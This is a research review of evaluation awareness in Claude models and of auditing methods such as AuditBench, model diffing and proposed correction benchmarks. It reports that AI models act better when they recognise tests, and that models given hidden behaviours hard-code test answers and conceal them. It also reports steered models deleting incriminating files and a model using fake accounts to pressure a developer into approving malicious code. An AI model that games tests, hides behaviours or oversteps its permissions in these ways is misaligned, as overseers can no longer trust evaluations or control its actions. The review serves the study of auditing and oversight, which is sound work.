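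Steering shows what happens when researchers force a direction to change, but not how much that direction matters in normal operation. To study this, Anthropic collected ten unsteered responses to each honeypot prompt from the early snapshot, because the final model produced too few responses that didn't mention testing. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the four features from the comparison predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly, so they explained little of the variation between responses.

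### Why awareness explains only part of the improvement

Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on certain tests. If awareness had played no role, suppressing it should have had no more effect than suppressing random features. If it had explained all of the improvement, suppressing it should have returned the model to about the level of its predecessors.

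How much of the improvement awareness could explain depends heavily on the test. On the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 improved on Sonnet 4 by about 11 percentage points, and the most effective steering reversed 8 or 9 of them. With only 100 prompts, the remaining two or three points could easily be chance, so the honeypots alone can't rule out that awareness explains nearly all of the improvement. On research sabotage, steering reversed only a few of more than 40 points, which is much better evidence of a real change.

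These proportions assume that Sonnet 4 is a fair baseline, but Anthropic compared a steered Sonnet 4.5 with an unsteered Sonnet 4. Anthropic expects awareness of being tested to affect other Claude models too. If suppressing that awareness in Sonnet 4 raised its misaligned actions from 11% to 20%, the gap between the two models would be 11 or 12 points with steering, about the same as without it. Awareness would then explain little of the difference between the models, even though it affected both. An auditor should steer both models in the same way before estimating how much of the improvement comes from awareness.

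Incomplete suppression would cause the opposite error. Each experiment suppressed one direction at a time, but Anthropic thinks awareness has many dimensions, so the final model might still have recognised some tests and behaved well because of it. Steering may also have affected the early snapshot more because its recognition of tests was weaker and easier to remove. Anthropic instead takes this difference as evidence that later training improved behaviour independently of awareness, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

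The zero on financial crimes is encouraging because the model rarely mentioned a test there even without steering. But it is an improvement only to the extent that earlier models misbehaved on the same prompts.

### Other explanations for the steering results

A direction that represents both awareness and good behaviour could also produce these results. Anthropic considers this unlikely because its prompt pairs did not mention right or wrong, and the texts that activated its features were not about ethics. The argument is weaker for one feature, which represents fake or suspicious content and also makes the model more likely to produce the word "fraud". Suppressing it might make the model worse at noticing suspicious payments or false records, which would lead it to misbehave in real companies as well as in tests.

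The four directions from prompt pairs have a clearer meaning but a weaker control. Anthropic applied the random features at the same strength as the other features, but the strengths of these four directions varied. A stronger push might cause more misbehaviour whatever the direction represents, so each direction needs random controls applied at its own strength.

Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. When the steered model deleted the incriminating files, it did not discuss the deletion, which Anthropic says is unusual for misbehaviour in this kind of scenario. The model may have carried out every available action without considering the consequences. But damage doesn't explain every case. The model that used the prohibited data wrote that it was violating the company's policy, so it still understood the rule. An auditor could check for damage by giving the steered model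 ordinary work and plainly harmful requests that involve no pretence. If it fails at the work or complies with the requests, suppressed awareness alone doesn't explain its behaviour.

Anthropic chose the steering strengths by hand, looking for large effects that left the model coherent, and excluded garbled responses. The 8% or 9% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use. A lower strength would probably have produced less misbehaviour, and a higher one might have produced more or made the model incoherent. Reporting results at several strengths, with random controls at each, would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of strength.

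Finally, the honeypots closely resembled scenarios used in training, so a model that had learned only to handle such scenarios would be expected to behave well on them. Steering also had its largest effect on this test, which would fit good behaviour that depends on recognising a familiar set-up. Anthropic could test this by repeating the later training without the honeypot-like scenarios, or with much more realistic ones, and comparing the results. That would be expensive for a model of this size, but Anthropic could use a smaller model to check whether such scenarios strengthen the features for fakery.

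None of this suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was secretly hostile. The feature comparison found no features for deception or secrecy, although Anthropic acknowledges this doesn't rule them out. Recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles. A monitor covering about 10% of the model's actions in staff coding sessions also found no increase in concerning behaviour over earlier models. But those sessions rarely offer a chance to hide a crime, so they provide little evidence about how the model would behave in situations like the honeypots.

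### The same question in later models

Later results suggest that auditors can't reliably judge how often a model recognises a test by counting how often it says so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but revealed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with both spoken and unspoken awareness of being tested. It notes that steering was also used in the alignment evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview.

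Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, reports that the model behaved better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures and significantly more often mentioned being tested. Such mentions appeared in about 6% of audit transcripts, mainly in the most extreme scenarios. This figure is not comparable with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5 because the scenarios and the auditor had changed.

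The team measured Sonnet 5's awareness of being tested with probes built from pairs of contrasting prompts, including a pair from the 2025 audit, and by asking the model after each conversation how likely it was that the conversation was a test. Both measures distinguished real coding sessions from fully simulated scenarios better than from more realistic ones. The probes could not tell real sessions from scenarios built from them, while the model's ratings could not pick out invented scenarios that ran on a real computer system. Tests that start from real work therefore seem harder to recognise, but the two measures disagree, so neither is reliable alone.

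Anthropic describes the effects of evaluation awareness on Sonnet 5's behaviour as modest so far. Its lightweight assessment of Sonnet 5 measured recognition of tests but did not include a steering test like the one on Sonnet 4.5. The company's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

A dispute over Claude Mythos 5 shows that the question remains open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave the model internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real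 developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being evaluated. The task was openly a security exercise, so knowing that it is in an exercise doesn't guarantee that a model will show restraint.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic used interpretability tools to judge whether evaluation awareness had shaped a substantive choice in each of the model's audit transcripts. It had in 43% of them, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. A model that suspects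 a test could become more careful, or it could take more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

If tests cannot show how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, developers have to rely more on monitoring it in use. But in December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research behind that report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

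## Which methods succeed on models with a known hidden behaviour?

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't show how often the methods give the right answer, because nobody knows for certain what the model learned. Researchers estimate that rate with model organisms, which are models they have given a hidden behaviour of their choosing. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave one auditing agent different sets of tools and counted how often it identified the behaviour.

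### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

All 56 AuditBench models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each of the 14 hidden behaviours has four models, one for each combination of two ways of implanting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in particular contexts. One resembles the fault in the coding example. When a programming problem is impossible, the model hard-codes the test answers and presents them as a complete solution.

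Half of the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 conversations, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that has the same behaviour. The models then went through secrecy training, in which another model tried to get each one to disclose its behaviour. In the supervised version, a filter rewrote any disclosures, and the edited conversations became the training data. The preference version trained the models to favour replies that hid the behaviour over replies that disclosed it.

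The auditing agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to a model, took notes and submitted up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations, which were plain chat and 12 additions to it.

Plain chat succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best configurations, at 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%, all used a helper model to write a varied batch of prompts and return the answers together. The helper can write the first words of the audited model's reply, have that model continue raw text outside any conversation, or have it write messages as if it were the user. In a separate study, an agent with introspection adapters reached 59%.

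Having a model write the user's messages can expose the context that triggers its behaviour. Some models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and when they write the user's messages, they often write as someone who works at Anthropic. With this tool, the auditing agent found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The agent rarely found it through plain chat, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped.

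The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles and the logit lens. They could be very useful on particular models. On a model trained on documents to oppose AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with plain chat, eight with autoencoder features and 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompt-writing tools. In the less favourable groups of models, the internal tools lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for models trained on conversations.

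The training method mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, success was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had supervised secrecy training, but 22.2% for those that learned from conversations and had preference training. In this hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. With 224 runs per tool in each group, a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

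The scoring is generous because the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Every AuditBench model also has a hidden behaviour, so the results can't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include normal models. A human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag the two normal ones. But with only two normal models, an audit that raised a false alarm half the time would still clear both in a quarter of cases.

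### Why good evidence may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. A judge who knew the hidden behaviour read each tool's output and decided whether it revealed the behaviour or pointed clearly towards it. Some tools did well on this test but barely helped the agent, or even made it less successful, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap arises because agents don't use the tools they have. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the model to continue raw text but had to write the prompts itself, it never used the tool. It succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the document-trained models whose behaviour the batch version of the same tool reliably exposed. When the agent could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

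Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those. On document-trained models with supervised secrecy training, steering lowered the success rate by 11 points. Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program, lowered it by 5 points. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

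The judge also had an easier task, because it knew the answer and only had to recognise a clue to it. For the model that hard-codes test answers, the autoencoder returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded by giving the model general coding questions and puzzles, but never tried an impossible problem.

Someone auditing a correction could avoid some of this difficulty by giving the agent a list of possible lessons to choose from, so that it doesn't have to invent hypotheses. An agent more capable than Haiku 4.5 might also make better use of the same tools.

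### Letting a language model read the differences

An auditor can also give both models' answers to a language model and ask it what changed. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with one based on sparse autoencoder features. Neither approach needs access to the internals of the models it compares.

In the reader method, both models answer the same 1,000 WildChat prompts. For each prompt, the reader lists differences between the two answers. A program turns these descriptions into vectors and groups similar ones, and the reader summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers". The method assigns each hypothesis to the model that showed the property more often, and discards it if that model accounts for less than 65% of the differences in the group.

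The feature method runs all the answers through a separate Llama model with a sparse autoencoder. It selects the features that are active in many more of one model's answers than the other's. A language model then turns these features into hypotheses.

To score a hypothesis, the team used answers to 500 new prompts. A judge decided which of the two answers fitted the hypothesis better, or that neither did:

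frequency = prompts where the judge chose an answer / all prompts

accuracy = choices that matched the predicted model / all choices

The two methods had similar scores, but the reader's hypotheses were more abstract. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the reader's hypothesis was that one version used more tables to organise information. The feature method's hypothesis was that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which form those tables. A direct count confirmed the increase, from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%.

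Both methods also found the harmful advice in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The reader's hypothesis about it had a frequency of only 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%, so the difference was rare but always identified the right model.

A hypothesis can have high accuracy even when the update changed the behaviour only under certain conditions. Suppose the earlier coding model edits tests on 800 of 1,000 tasks, and half of those 800 announce a check. The corrected model stops editing tests when a check is announced but otherwise behaves as before. The hypothesis "edits tests less often" then has an accuracy of 100%, because the judge chooses neither answer when both models cheat and the formula leaves those tasks out. The frequency is 40%, but that figure doesn't show which tasks changed. An auditor should therefore calculate the frequency separately for tasks with and without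 each cue.

### The assumption that neither method found

Kempf and colleagues' other model organism was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption. Both correctly identified that the model's answers had become shorter and sometimes repetitive, but this was a side effect of the training.

The assumption that the user is female did appear when the team asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But a language model judged only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts likely to bring it out. The team collected 200 answers from each model to each of these prompts. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the fine-tuned model and the original. A further test on 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent. It classified one answer containing "especially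 for women" as assuming a female user and a very similar answer as neutral.

The reader could hardly have reported a difference that did not appear in the text. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that target the behaviour, and think that access to the model's internals might have exposed the assumption. When auditing a correction, auditors can use the training examples to help choose these prompts. Matched coding tasks, for example, would give the model many more chances to edit a test than a thousand ordinary chats would.

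### Are model organisms too easy to read, or too damaged?

These scores are useful only if model organisms resemble the models that developers audit, and researchers disagree about how any mismatch affects the results. Some worry that artificial training makes a behaviour too easy to find. Minder and colleagues, for example, traced the readable differences in their models to overfitting.

Szablewski and colleagues tested this concern on 54 model organisms in July 2026 and expanded the set to 61 in October. Each was a small model with one of three harmless habits: repeating false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military contexts. The team taught each habit in six ways, using conversations, documents or preference pairs, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. A seventh method was more realistic because it built the habit into the preference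 data from the model's original training, with no separate fine-tuning.

All versions of a model showed the habit about equally often, but the habit was much easier to find in some versions than in others, and their ranking varied by habit. The realistic method usually produced models in which the habit was among the hardest to find with activation oracles or steering. Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the habit clearly harder to find in two and easier in two, and it made little difference in four.

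Distillation had a larger effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 more models on answers written by the first set, and each student had a different base model from its teacher. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in students of trained models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. They suggest that a student may not pick up the unnatural style of the original training data because it learns from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers.

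If larger models behave the same way, AuditBench probably overstates how well activation oracles would work on a behaviour that arose in normal training. The tools may also rank differently on models made in other ways. AuditBench doesn't match its models on how often they show their behaviours, so some of the gap between 51.3% and 22.2% may reflect how strong the behaviour is rather than how well the model hides it. However, results from models with about a billion parameters and a preference for Italian food are weak evidence about a 70-billion-parameter model with a secret loyalty.

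The other concern is that the training damages the models. *How to train your model organism* cites work by Tan and others, who found that many published model organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than the models they came from. Some also repeat their training data. Of about 18,600 completions from smaller Qwen versions of AuditBench's document-trained models, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. Of a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour.

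Repetition like this probably helps the tool that prompts a model to continue raw text, which did especially well on models trained on documents. That success would help little in auditing a correction, because the developers already have the training data.

At first, AuditBench's preference-trained models had another fault, which was that they sometimes kept writing after their answer and invented the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The success rate for plain chat fell only from about 37% to 35.5%, so the fault hadn't affected that figure much.

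Models that have lost some of their abilities can be easier or harder to audit. *How to train your model organism* describes 163 models with a bias in medical questions related to the patient's gender, age or race. For the racial bias, the activations of models that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more relevant words (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, the activations of models that had kept more of their general chat ability revealed fewer (−0.40). An auditor therefore can't tell from the lost ability alone whether to adjust a benchmark score upwards or downwards.

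The proposed remedies conflict too. Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data made their models less readable. In the medical models, however, mixing in chat data changed the style of the written reasoning and made it easier to distinguish from the original model's. *How to train your model organism* instead recommends preference training, then averaging the trained model's weights with the original's. In one example, the model kept its age bias when the trained version made up 80% of the average, and its other abilities partly recovered.

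### From naming a behaviour to choosing between rules

An auditor examining a correction has some advantages that auditors in AuditBench lacked. AuditBench's internal tools examined only the model under audit, whereas Szablewski and colleagues generally got their strongest results by comparing a model with the one it came from. Developers who correct a model have both versions, so the internal tools may do better on corrections than their AuditBench scores suggest. The developers can also read the training examples and repeat the training.

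An AuditBench agent succeeds if it reports that a model hard-codes test answers, but the developers of the coding correction already know about the cheating and want to know when it will return. The closest AuditBench behaviours are those that depend on context, which plain chat often failed to reveal. Having the model write the user's messages might reveal the correction's template or its announced check, but every corrective prompt contains both, so the auditor would still not know whether either one controls the cheating.

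The nearest existing benchmark is in *Pando*, where Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Some models explained the true rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently explained a false rule based on other information. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one internal tool, and then had to predict new ones.

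When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which follows a computation through the model, did not reliably help.

Damage to the models' general abilities may explain part of the logit lens result. *How to train your model organism* retrained 80 of these models and found that the lens tended to improve most on those whose abilities recovered most.

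*Pando* has two features that a benchmark for corrections needs: a plausible but false rival to the true rule, and a score based on predictions. But its models learned a rule from scratch and were never corrected. No published benchmark appears to include models that learned different, known lessons from the same correction.

### A benchmark for corrections

The coding example suggests how to build one. The designers would first train many copies of a model to cheat on programming tasks, using several training methods. They would then have to check that the habit survives further fine-tuning. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning a model organism to audit it may accidentally erase the behaviour. If 400 neutral examples stop the cheating, the organism can't be used to study what 400 corrective examples teach.

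Next, the designers would teach different copies different lessons. They could give each copy documents that favour one lesson, then apply the same 400 corrective examples to every copy, much as Li and colleagues produced different values from the same chats about cheese. This may not work for every lesson. In simpler classification experiments, *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* found that when two features always occur together in training, models usually learn the stronger one. To teach a weaker lesson, such as behaving well only in the correction's format, the designers might have to add undisclosed examples of cheating in other formats. Those examples would leave their own traces, so the designers should report results for these copies separately.

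The designers should define what each copy learned by how it behaves, since it may not have learned what they intended. They would run every copy on a large set of matched tasks that vary the template, the announced check and the kind of cheating. Some copies would follow a mixture of rules, and a few of these should stay in the benchmark because real models may do the same. All the copies should look equally honest on tasks that resemble the correction, so that an ordinary test can't tell them apart. The benchmark should also include copies with harmless fine-tuning, to measure false alarms.

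AuditBench's scoring would not work here, because an agent with ten guesses could list all five lessons and always succeed. The auditor should instead predict how likely each copy is to cheat on new tasks. The Brier score, a standard measure for such forecasts, is the average of

(predicted probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the model cheats and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a copy cheats on 5% of tasks with a visible check and 60% of tasks without one. The table gives the expected scores for two auditors.

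| Auditor's conclusion | Predicted cheating, with and without a check | Score with a check | Score without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not cheat | 2%, 2% | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Do not cheat where checks are visible | 5%, 60% | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The auditors do equally well on tasks with a visible check, even though one of them has the wrong lesson. The benchmark therefore needs many tasks where the lessons lead to different results, and should report scores on those tasks separately.

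Each tool should be compared with an auditor who has the training examples, both models and the same budget for running them, but no special tools. Otherwise a tool could get credit for finding something that a few well-chosen prompts would have revealed. The prompts used for scoring must stay hidden, or the auditor could run the model on them. Five lessons, three ways of teaching the cheating and four random seeds would require 60 corrected models, about as many as AuditBench has, plus the controls.
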